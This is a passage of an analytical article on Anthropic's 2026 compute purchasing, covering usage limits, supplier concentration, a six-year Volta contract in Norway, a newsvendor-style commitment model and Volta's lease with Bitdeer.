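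Ookla's count probably exaggerates the gap. Ookla classes a day as serious when a service draws more than ten times its median number of daily reports, measured over a period that starts in January 2025. Claude had far fewer users then, which lowers its median and makes the threshold easier to cross. ChatGPT accounted for four of the five largest days in the data. Outages can also come from faulty software rather than a shortage of compute, and a count of user complaints doesn't distinguish between the two.

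Limits on use are better evidence, because Anthropic sets them deliberately. In September it cut the weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, by 17%, according to Verdantix's *Enterprise Software Vendors Should Heed Warning From Anthropic's Usage Limit Reduction* (2026). By then Anthropic had been renting SpaceX's Memphis machines for almost four months. In November the research firm Futurum found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude. Patience, who published the result, reports 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

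The survey question covers more than a physical shortage. Plan limits are partly a matter of pricing, since customers who reach them can often pay for more. Companies that use Claude for long programming jobs will also reach any limit sooner than companies that use a chatbot to draft emails. These differences could explain some of the gap between 62% and 37%.

Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for compute suggests that it had little to spare. It told investors that in the third quarter it had bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that Anthropic named this spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme as the two main causes of its $567 million operating loss.

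In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, says an AI lab whose data centres are late can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. By the autumn, Anthropic was limiting usage and buying the more expensive compute.

Volta could not ease the 2026 shortage, because its first machines will start running around the turn of the year at the earliest. Anthropic signed the deal for capacity in 2027 and later. But its experience in the spring and summer gave it a strong reason to reserve any site that already had power, as Tydal did.

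### Suppliers that compete with Anthropic and own its shares

In its S-1, Anthropic called its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". According to Forlini, it warned that because all three sell their own AI products, they may "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce. It also warned that they can see how much compute it uses and how its business runs, and could use that knowledge to compete with it.

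The warning shows a plausible motive for Anthropic to look for other suppliers, and Forlini reports that reducing this dependence is a purpose of Anthropic Direct. The warning doesn't show that Amazon or Google has held back capacity, because a company has to list such risks in a share-offering document whether or not they have happened.

Anthropic also depends on the same companies for sales, and renting machines in Norway does not change that. Businesses can buy Claude through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, which accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is nearly $8 billion of the $16.3 billion in first-half revenue.

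Google and Amazon have also invested heavily in Anthropic. Zinner found in the S-1 that Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same kind in April. These purchases are almost certainly the $15 billion from hyperscalers that Anthropic (2026) included in its $65 billion funding round in May, so they shouldn't be added to the round's total. Microsoft is also a shareholder.

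The shares give these companies little formal power. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, although each can waive its own limit. In the November amendment, Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners".

The terms of further funding matter more. Google has agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030 if it meets conditions in certain compute agreements and reaches revenue targets. Anthropic had drawn none of it by 30 June. Google may postpone the part tied to revenue. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones under their commercial agreements.

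Amazon's condition discourages diversification because it rewards Anthropic financially for going ahead with Amazon's capacity. Amazon also has leverage over Anthropic through $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. The loans were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have raised Amazon's stake above 12%. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

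Rolfes describes the hyperscalers as "financing their customer", and the description also fits Broadcom, whose notes of up to $42 billion can pay only for chip rent. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to Sean, and has since raised tens of billions more from its share offering. It could therefore probably turn down a supplier's money in 2026 if the conditions were bad, but it would find it harder to turn down the supplier's machines.

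The wish to avoid depending on rivals explains the Volta deal better than the SpaceX one, because Volta only rents out machines, while SpaceX trains its own Grok models. Nvidia may also be a rival, since Morningstar's interviewer mentioned reports that it was developing open models to compete with Anthropic's. Even after signing with Volta, Anthropic kept buying more from Google and Microsoft. If independence from the hyperscalers was its main aim, the Norwegian contract was a very small step towards it.

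### Price and bargaining power

In 2026 Anthropic was in a poor position to use competing offers to negotiate lower prices, as a buyer with several suppliers usually can, because it needed nearly everything on offer. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute was about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter, assuming the bill includes all of it. If that short-term compute had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss for the quarter.

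Anthropic hasn't said which contracts it counts as short-term. SpaceX's is the most likely candidate, since the price published in May was $3.75 billion a quarter and Anthropic later enlarged the deal. If SpaceX accounts for most of the $5.0 billion, Anthropic has been paying extra for a contract that either side can soon end, and a six-year contract such as Volta's is a way to stop paying that premium.

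The neoclouds don't seem to be undercutting one another by much. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts Lambda's price for Vera Rubin machines at about $16 million a year per megawatt, the same as Nscale's and not far above Volta's. The matching prices look more like a going rate than the result of hard bargaining.

Anthropic may have more to gain by doing some of the supplier's work itself. 22V Research estimates that a building with power but no computers costs about $2 million a year per megawatt. Volta's rent to Bitdeer is about $2.4 million per IT megawatt. If Anthropic leased halls like these directly and obtained the chips separately, it could keep some of what it would otherwise pay a company like Volta to arrange the financing and run the service. Anthropic can therefore cite Anthropic Direct in its next negotiation with a neocloud, though only where it has time to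 find its own site.

Anthropic has more bargaining power with the hyperscalers than it appears to. By Sean's calculation, the minimum it has agreed to pay Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion of signed future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September, so Amazon would not want to lose it as a customer. But Anthropic has already committed that money until 2036, so it can use this bargaining power only when negotiating for additional capacity. Patience argues that the hyperscalers have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs, and so over the prices its customers pay, because they own most of the capacity. That is probably right while compute is scarce.

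### The software that spreads the work

Anthropic can use such different suppliers only because it has written software to run Claude on several kinds of chip. A program tuned for Nvidia's GPUs won't run unchanged on a TPU or a Trainium chip, because each chip family has its own programming tools and fast routines for a model's calculations. Anthropic has to prepare a version of Claude for each family and check that the versions give equally good answers.

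With those versions in place, a "proprietary orchestration layer" decides which jobs run on which chips across the various clouds, Forlini reports from the S-1. The aim is to keep costs down and avoid relying on any one supplier. Anthropic wrote that the layer took "years of significant investment to build". In its spring 2026 announcement of a larger TPU deal, Anthropic cited another benefit, that it can match each job to the chips best suited to it.

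If one cloud has a fault, Anthropic can in principle send new customer requests to machines elsewhere. These requests are the easiest work to move because each is small and a different copy of the model can answer the next one. Training a large model is much harder to move. It keeps thousands of connected chips busy on one job for weeks, and switching to another chip family partway through would mean adapting and retesting the training software.

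If every supplier's chips are already busy, losing one supplier means some customers wait, however well the software distributes the rest of the work. Moving jobs between suppliers also doesn't reduce any minimum commitment Anthropic has made. Patience suggests that companies building on Claude ask how quickly Anthropic could shift work to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if a smaller provider failed. Anthropic has not published an answer.

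The orchestration layer explains how Anthropic can divide its work among Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, but it explains much less about Anthropic's use of neoclouds. Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Volta all offer Nvidia systems, and moving Claude between Nvidia data centres takes far less new software than moving it to a TPU. Anthropic could therefore have rented from all five without being able to run Claude on Trainium.

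### What the suppliers gain

The suppliers may have driven these deals at least as much as Anthropic did. Nvidia sells chips to Google and Amazon, but both also design chips that compete with Nvidia's. The independent clouds that buy Nvidia's systems don't have chips of their own, so Nvidia has a reason to help them grow. Nvidia and the computer maker Dell invested in Volta, 钟 reports, and both stand to earn money from the equipment at Tydal. Nvidia has also backed Lambda.

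A young cloud company gains too, because having a famous customer makes it easier to borrow. The doubt 钟 relayed about the Volta deal is an extreme version of this argument.

Volta and Anthropic also share an investor, Altimeter. It co-led Volta's $300 million funding round, announced in August, and was one of four firms that led Anthropic's round in May. Altimeter gains both if Anthropic gets its compute and if Volta becomes more valuable. This makes the contract a less independent endorsement of Volta than it first appears, but it doesn't show that Altimeter arranged the contract, since large technology investors often hold stakes on both sides of a deal.

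AMD has gone further and is investing $5 billion directly in Anthropic, which it also plans to supply with two gigawatts of GPUs, Stanciuc reports. Because AMD is both an investor and a supplier, it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have chosen its chips on price and quality alone.

Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity was the main cause, though. It was rationing its customers and paying extra for capacity at short notice. If it had been renting mainly to suit its suppliers, it should have been accumulating machines it didn't need. It also had more than enough cash to refuse an investment that came with unwanted chips. The suppliers' interests explain why a seven-month-old company could offer Anthropic 121 megawatts of new Nvidia systems, which it accepted because it was short of capacity.

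Nvidia's help has limits, too. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective". According to Patience, Nvidia's commitments apply only once a neocloud has found its own financing and has capacity running. A neocloud with no other lenders therefore can't rely on Nvidia to start a project.

### How concentrated the supply remains

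Counting suppliers makes Anthropic look more diversified than it is, because the contracts differ so much in size. One way to correct for this is to square each supplier's share of the total, add the squares and divide one by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. Four suppliers score four if their shares are equal, and close to one if a single supplier has nearly all the business.

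The calculation below covers nine companies that sell cloud capacity to Anthropic: Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda, Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave. Bloomberg put Akamai's deal at $1.8 billion in May, but *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic had since committed about $11.6 billion. Akamai disclosed the tie in its filings, but Anthropic doesn't name Akamai in its prospectus. That makes it less surprising that accounts of the prospectus don't mention Volta, whose reported contract is slightly smaller.

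The nine contracts total $504.6 billion at their full published or reported sizes. This is not a reliable estimate of what Anthropic will pay, but it is accurate enough to calculate rough shares. The "firmer" rows include only $25 billion for SpaceX and exclude the conditional contracts with Nscale and Lambda. They include the full Akamai, Volta and CoreWeave contracts, although nobody outside those deals knows how firm the commitments are.

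| Measure | Largest share | Three largest together | Equivalent number of equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, full sizes | Google, 24% | Google, SpaceX and Amazon, 70% | 5.4 |
| Suppliers, firmer sums only | Google, 37% | Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 84% | 3.7 |
| Chip designers, full sizes | Nvidia, 54% | Nvidia, Google and Amazon, 100% | 2.5 |
| Chip designers, firmer sums only | Google, 37% | Google, Amazon and Nvidia, 100% | 3.0 |

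The nine suppliers provide about as much diversification as five or six equal-sized ones, or fewer than four if only the firmer sums are counted. Volta accounts for 2% of the full total, so removing it would barely change any row.

The chip figures assume that Google's contract is all for TPUs, Amazon's is all for Trainium and the other seven are all for Nvidia's GPUs. This assumption is least certain for Akamai and CoreWeave, but Nvidia would still have about half of the full total without them. If only the firmer sums are counted, Nvidia's share falls to 30%, because most of its lead comes from SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. If those three contracts ended, Anthropic's mix of chip designs would be well balanced, but the company would be seriously short of chips.

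AMD is missing from the table because its deal has no published price. If the companies agree on terms, AMD's two gigawatts would be a large addition and would give Anthropic a fourth chip designer.

The table also leaves out chips that Anthropic leases directly. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases, and the later TPU capacity could add $125 billion to $150 billion. If the leased chips are all TPUs and the two sums don't overlap, including them would raise Google's designs to about half of the total and reduce Nvidia's to a little over a third. 22V Research also expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips to fall after peaking in 2027, and expects chips made with Broadcom, chiefly TPUs, to exceed 70% by the end of the decade. By then Anthropic could rent from many more companies and still rely mostly on TPUs, which are designed by Google, a competitor that owns shares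 in Anthropic.

All these designs need memory chips, so a shortage would affect Volta's Nvidia systems and Google's TPUs at the same time, and signing with another cloud company would not help. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, three of the world's main memory makers, joined Anthropic's May funding round as strategic partners.

Nscale, Lambda, Volta and CoreWeave account for about $96 billion of the full total, or 19%. Some of their risks are separate, so using four neoclouds is safer than using one if a building, a landlord or a local power supply causes problems. Lambda's missed deadline in Texas didn't delay construction in Tydal, and a fault in the Norwegian grid wouldn't affect West Virginia.

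A delay to Vera Rubin chips would still hold up Nscale, Lambda and Volta together. All three also need lenders willing to finance AI chips, and those lenders have become cautious. CoreWeave is larger and better known than Volta, yet Patience puts the yield on its unsecured bonds, which have no collateral, at around 15%. It isn't public whether Volta, Nscale and Lambda will borrow from the same banks and funds, but this may not matter much because lenders tend to react to the same news.

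The neoclouds Nscale, Lambda and Volta also share a customer, and each has to persuade lenders that Anthropic will pay for six years. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, lenders could lose confidence in all three projects at once, but the harm to Anthropic would be smaller because it would need less compute by then. A general credit squeeze while demand was still rising would hurt Anthropic more, because several neoclouds could fail to deliver when it had no spare machines elsewhere.

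## What a six-year commitment says about expected demand

Anthropic has to order compute a year or more before it knows how much customers will want. It risks paying for machines it can't use if it orders too much, and having to rent short-term compute at a higher price or turn customers away if it orders too little. The amount it signs for depends on how likely and how expensive it thinks each mistake would be, so a contract suggests how Anthropic weighs those risks rather than a single forecast of demand.

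### The commitment rule

Suppose that long-term capacity costs c per unit whether or not the buyer uses it. Short-term capacity costs more, s per unit, but the buyer rents it only when it runs short. A buyer that has already committed to some amount is considering one more unit. That unit adds c to its bill for certain. It saves s if demand exceeds the existing commitment, because the buyer then has one unit less to rent at short notice, and it saves nothing otherwise. The average saving is s multiplied by the chance that demand exceeds the commitment. The buyer should keep adding units while the saving is larger than c and stop when

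chance that demand exceeds the commitment = c ÷ s.

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

If short-term capacity costs 1.5 times as much as long-term capacity (s = 1.5c), the buyer should stop adding long-term capacity once the chance of needing more falls to two in three. It therefore commits to a fairly low amount and expects to buy short-term capacity as well.

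If no short-term capacity exists, a shortage costs the buyer the revenue it would have earned, so that lost revenue replaces s. With revenue of 2c per unit of compute, the buyer should stop adding commitments when the chance of running short is one in two, which is the median of its forecasts. It commits to more than it would if short-term capacity were available, because losing the revenue is worse than paying a premium for machines.

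Suppose a buyer thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 400 units. It should commit to 200 units if it can top up at 1.5c, 250 if each unit of unmet demand would lose it 2c in revenue, and 325 if each would lose it 4c. Its demand forecast is the same in all three cases, averaging 250 units, but an outsider who saw only the contracts might think it had become much more optimistic. The buyer also loses little by missing the ideal amount. When it can top up at 1.5c, committing to 250 units instead of 200 raises its average total cost by only about 2%.

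This simple version treats spare compute as worthless, although an AI company can use it for research. If a spare unit is worth v to the researchers, the stopping point becomes (c − v) ÷ (s − v). With v at half of c and s at 1.5c, the stopping point falls from two in three to one in two, and the buyer in the example commits to 250 units instead of 200. A large commitment may therefore partly reflect the value of compute for research rather than confidence about customer demand.

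The chance of needing an extra unit can change over a six-year contract, but the rule still works if the buyer uses the average chance over the whole term. Suppose the chance is 30% in the first year, 50% in the second, 70% in the third, 80% in the fourth and 85% in each of the last two. The average is two-thirds, so at s = 1.5c the unit is just worth taking, even though the buyer will probably not need it in the first year. A growing company can sensibly sign for more than it can use straight away. It can also wait until it knows more before signing for the later years, if someone can build the data centres in time.

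The rule's most serious omission is bankruptcy. It counts every wasted dollar equally, but a company that runs out of cash in a bad year can't profit from the good ones. The buyer that commits to 250 units and earns 2c on each one it sells can't cover its compute bill if demand is below 125 units, which has about an 8% chance of happening. With enough cash in reserve to pay for 50 units, it could cover the bill at any level of demand in the range.

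### What Amodei has said about buying too much

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries mainly that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue came to $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. It would also be ruined if the growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold. He thought Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not for the full tenfold growth.

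He had sounded more cautious two months earlier, at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. EconoTimes reports that he said Anthropic planned around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considered plausible. If he meant that Anthropic commits only to the compute it would need in that scenario, it would have about a 90% chance of running short. Under the rule, this would be the right commitment only if short-term compute cost about 11% more than long-term compute.

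The remark makes more sense as a test of whether Anthropic could pay its bills. In the example with 100 to 400 units, demand at the 10th percentile is 130 units. Selling those at 2c each would pay for 260 units of compute, if the company has no other costs. A buyer could therefore pass the test and still commit to slightly more than it expects to need on average. This reading fits the EconoTimes report that the policy is meant to preserve Anthropic's ability to meet its obligations. It also removes most of the conflict with what Amodei said in February.

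Revenue then grew faster than tenfold a year, a pace for which Anthropic hadn't bought enough compute. At that pace, annualized revenue would have risen from $10 billion in January to about $42 billion by mid-August, but in the third quarter it was $68 billion. The 2026 shortage doesn't show that Anthropic planned badly, because a company that limits its purchases to avoid bankruptcy will run short of compute when demand is very high.

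Amodei had been saying for almost a year that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, and he repeated the point to CNBC on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026) treats this as an admission that should worry investors in chips and data centres, but a buyer that is unsure of demand can still have good reasons to sign a long contract.

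### The third quarter and the price of running short

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 give an idea of the cost of having committed to too little compute. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, but the cost of compute and infrastructure rose 77%, to $9.86 billion. Rijo reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but had little to do with compute. It came mostly from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, which grew as Anthropic's valuation rose.

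The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute expense in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The company blamed most of the fall on the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, but it hasn't published the premium it paid.

If compute spending had stayed at the second quarter's share of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on compute in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. If the premium accounted for the whole difference, the short-term machines would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts. Short-term compute would then have been about 50% more expensive, which happens to match s = 1.5c. This rough estimate could be too low, because Anthropic was also using its compute more efficiently, which would hide part of the premium. It could also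 be too high, because price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth and some of the new machines may have gone to research.

The evidence that SpaceX supplied this short-term compute is now stronger. SpaceX reported $5,028 million of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", and Bloomberg reported on 29 October that this customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the two sums match but caution that neither company connects them in its filing.

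At a premium of 50%, a buyer following the rule would rent some short-term compute in most periods, so Anthropic's decision to rent some isn't a sign of a mistake. The quantity is more striking, since on the same assumption short-term machines made up about two-fifths of all the capacity Anthropic paid for in the quarter.

In February, Amodei gave a simplified account in which an AI company makes a profit if it underestimated demand, because customers use machines meant for research, and a loss if it overestimated demand. Anthropic underestimated demand in 2026 but still made an operating loss, because it rented more machines at a premium instead of shifting enough existing machines from research to customers. His account isn't far off, though, since Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

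### The revenue these commitments require

Anthropic's 10 November amendment lists $70.7 billion in payments due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total due before the end of 2030. The 2 November amendment listed $69.8 billion and $447.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The 10 November figures imply payments of about $381 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion is due mostly between 2031 and 2045, at an average of $30 billion a year.

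The table shows the revenue that would correspond to these payments at different ratios of revenue to compute. Amodei's February example, which he called a toy model, has $100 billion of compute and $150 billion of revenue. The growth column shows the steady quarterly growth from the third quarter of 2026 that would produce the first year's revenue.

| Revenue per dollar of compute | Basis | Revenue needed, October 2026 to September 2027 | Growth needed per quarter | Revenue needed per year, October 2027 to December 2030 |
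|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Revenue only matches the payments | $71 billion | 2% | $117 billion |
| $1.50 | Amodei's example | $106 billion | 19% | $176 billion |
| $1.72 | Third quarter of 2026 | $122 billion | 25% | $202 billion |
| $2.08 | Second quarter of 2026 | $147 billion | 34% | $244 billion |

Over the whole period through 2030, the $451.6 billion would correspond to about $777 billion of revenue at the third quarter's ratio, or $939 billion at the second quarter's.

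Anthropic also has staff and other costs, which came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding donation charges. If they stayed at that level, Anthropic would need about $93 billion of revenue in the first year to break even, which would take growth of 13% a quarter. These costs will probably rise, so $93 billion is a low estimate.

Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue over the same four quarters would be $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace, and $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing as it had been. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by $6.8 billion in the second, the first time in their records that the increase had shrunk. The higher figure would cover the compute payments and all other costs with plenty left over, while the lower one would cover the compute payments but not all the other costs.

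It is hard to know how much of the slowdown came from weaker demand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it mainly to competition, because the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped for a while and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But a company rationing customers can't sell more than its machines can serve, and the survey Patience published suggests that Anthropic was still turning away work in the autumn. Revenue in such a quarter is a lower limit on demand, so the slowdown is weak evidence that customers were losing interest.

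These calculations leave out arrangements without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimates could add $150 billion to $175 billion over time. The first year's bill could also exceed $70.7 billion if Anthropic's published total counts SpaceX's machines only until the earliest exit dates and Anthropic keeps them longer.

The later payments are also less certain. Of the $69.8 billion Anthropic first reported for the 12 months, only about 6% came from contracts that were conditional or already terminable. For everything due after September 2027, the share was about a quarter. Anthropic has kept more freedom for the years it can predict least, as a buyer worried about overcommitting would.

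### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised far less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), many customers can reduce their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up most of the rest.

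At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains as revenue that customers have contracted for but the company hasn't yet earned. This is slightly more than the reported value of the Volta contract alone, and about 15% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the first 12 months. Some of that revenue may come after those 12 months, so it probably covers less than 15% of those payments, unless customers have signed large new contracts since June.

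So far, customers have mostly used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by the end of September. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the previous year, together accounting for 74% of revenue, so losing any one customer is unlikely to matter much. But many could leave at once if a rival released a clearly better model or if companies cut their AI budgets in a recession.

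Some of the demand may disappear because of Anthropic's own rules. The company estimates that customers that violated its usage policy accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $2 billion. Competition could also force Anthropic to charge less per token, the small unit of text by which it bills usage. Customers could then keep every machine busy without bringing in enough money to pay for the machines.

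Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move businesses into non-cancellable, multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for minimum spending. These contracts would reduce the mismatch, but the discounts lower the revenue Anthropic earns from each dollar of compute.

Cash is a better protection for now. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the roughly $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was a positive $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The share offering raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The remaining cash and the offering proceeds total about $212 billion, before fees and any spending since September.

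If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, other costs didn't rise and compute payments stayed flat after the first year, this cash would last until some time in 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the cash would run out around the beginning of 2029. Anthropic could also drop some of its conditional contracts. It has therefore committed to far more than its present revenue can support, but a year or two without growth wouldn't bankrupt it, as it would have if Anthropic had committed to Amodei's $1 trillion a year.

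Investors seem to expect more growth than the commitments require. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time depended on revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At the third quarter's ratio, the committed payments up to 2030 would correspond to average revenue of about $202 billion a year. This comparison is rough because payments in 2030 may be higher than the average. Still, Anthropic would have to contract for much more compute to reach the revenue PitchBook estimated. The contracts suggest that Anthropic hopes for that growth but isn't willing to risk its survival on it.

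### The delay to pretraining

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large collection of text and other data. The delay reduces Anthropic's need for compute in December, but it hardly changes the case for a six-year contract, because six weeks is about 2% of six years and Anthropic still plans to do the training. Most of the delay would also have passed before Volta's first machines were available.

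Anthropic can also use the machines in the meantime. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers' tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes puts total compute and infrastructure spending at $8.9 billion for the same period. If the two figures are comparable, research and internal work took most of the compute, and even a short gap in training could free a lot of it for customers who have been hitting their limits. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone, but that exceeds the EconoTimes total, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

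In the same announcement, Amodei paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The pause could affect demand for compute more than the training delay does. If rivals release better models while Anthropic waits, its customers can switch, but the minimum commitments stay the same.

### Will the chips be worth their rent in the sixth year?

If the Volta contract runs for six years from delivery, Anthropic will still be renting Vera Rubin machines from Volta in 2032. By then Nvidia will probably have released several newer generations. How long such machines stay useful is still unsettled in the AI server market.

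Companies that own servers must choose a useful life, the number of years over which they spread the purchase cost in their accounts. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of choosing useful lives that were too long, given Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. Amazon had already cut the useful life of some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, because of the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its figure to five and a half years.

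The best evidence that chips stay useful for years is that customers keep paying for old ones. SpaceX's Memphis site opened in 2024, and many of its chips are from a generation Nvidia announced in 2022. Anthropic still agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, apparently at a premium, in a deal that could run until May 2029. Older chips can also run smaller models or do non-urgent work, which leaves the newest ones for training.

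However, this evidence comes from a severe shortage, when customers would take almost any working chip. If supply catches up before 2032, the same machines could lose value quickly. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPU leases were worried enough about this to want Broadcom's guarantee. Power is also a problem for old chips, because a site has a limited supply and newer chips usually do more computing per megawatt. Keeping an old machine running can therefore mean giving up a better one.

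Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the machines will be worth running in 2032 with whether they will be worth the reported price. A machine is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the electricity, space and staff it needs. At Tydal, the building's rent is a small part of the reported price, and most of the rest presumably pays for computers that Volta will have bought years earlier. The machines could be well worth running in 2032 even with electricity added, but it is much more doubtful that they will be worth $14 million a year per megawatt.

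Suppose that the market price of a given amount of computing falls by 20% a year. Computing that costs $100 in the first year would cost $33 in the sixth, and a fair fixed rent would be the six-year average, about $61 a year. The customer would pay much less than the market price in the first year and nearly twice the market price in the last. Overpaying in the sixth year wouldn't prove that the contract was a mistake, because the customer would have underpaid in the first. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, the fair rent would be about $78 and the sixth-year market price $59, a much smaller gap.

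The main danger for Anthropic is that compute prices fall faster than both sides assumed when they set the rent. Then a competitor that signed later, or for a shorter term, would have cheaper compute. Anthropic could limit the damage if its contract let it replace the machines or renegotiate the price partway through, but the terms aren't public. The value of the machines after the sixth year matters even more for Volta, because its lease on the building continues.

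### How little the Volta contract reveals

On the reported terms, Anthropic would pay Volta about $1.7 billion a year, roughly 2% of the payments due in the 12 months to September 2027. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute, that would correspond to about $2.9 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic added almost twice that in a single quarter, even though its growth slowed that quarter.

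The contract would make sense whether Anthropic expected no growth or expected revenue to double every few months. In the third quarter, it was renting short-term compute at a rate of $20 billion a year. Even without growth, it could use the Norwegian machines to replace less than a tenth of that compute and pay less for the same work.

The price is also weak evidence about expected demand because it is ordinary, falling within the rough range of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt that Amodei gave in February.

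If Anthropic followed something like the commitment rule and short-term compute costs 50% more, it must have expected at least a two-in-three chance, averaged over the six years, of needing these 121 megawatts. If spare machines are useful for research, a one-in-two chance could have been enough. Both figures are minimums, so the contract is also consistent with Anthropic being almost certain that it would need the capacity.

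## The gap between a six-year contract and a sixteen-year lease

Anthropic's reported contract with Volta lasts six years, but Volta can't leave the halls at Tydal for ten. Over the four years after the contract ends, Volta will owe Bitdeer about $1.2 billion in rent, and it hasn't announced a customer for that period. The gap is probably less dangerous than it looks, because a customer paying about a fifth of Anthropic's price would cover the rent and electricity. Volta's more urgent problem is borrowing the money for the machines at an interest rate the project can afford.

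### What Volta owes Bitdeer

Bitdeer (2026) published the main terms of the lease on 4 August. Volta's subsidiary is to pay about $4.7 billion over sixteen years for space and services, and electricity is charged separately. It may extend the lease once, by eight years, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. It may leave after ten years without paying a fee.

The $4.7 billion averages about $294 million a year, but Volta's rent rises by 3% annually. If the first year's rent is R, the sixteen annual payments add up to R × (1.03¹⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.03, or about 20.2 × R. The first year's rent is therefore about $233 million, and the tenth year's is about $304 million.

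| Years of the lease | Total rent if level | Total rent with 3% rises | Volta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $1.76 billion | $1.51 billion | Anthropic's reported payments cover the rent |
| 7 to 10 | $1.18 billion | $1.16 billion | Volta owes the rent and has announced no customer |
| 11 to 16 | $1.76 billion | $2.03 billion | Volta owes the rent only if it stays |
| 17 to 24 | Not applicable | About $3.3 billion | Volta owes the rent only if it extends the lease |

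The yearly rent increases make little difference to the four-year gap, which falls near the middle of the lease, but they matter more for the amount Bitdeer can rely on. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, put the firmly committed part of the lease at about $2.7 billion, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026). Ten years of level rent would total $2.9 billion, so his figure evidently allows for the lower rent at the start. Volta may never owe the other $2 billion in Bitdeer's headline figure.

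In the table, the lease and Anthropic's contract start on the same day. But the rent probably starts when Bitdeer hands over a hall, while Anthropic probably starts paying only when the machines work. Volta would then pay rent for some months before Anthropic's payments begin.

### The letters of credit

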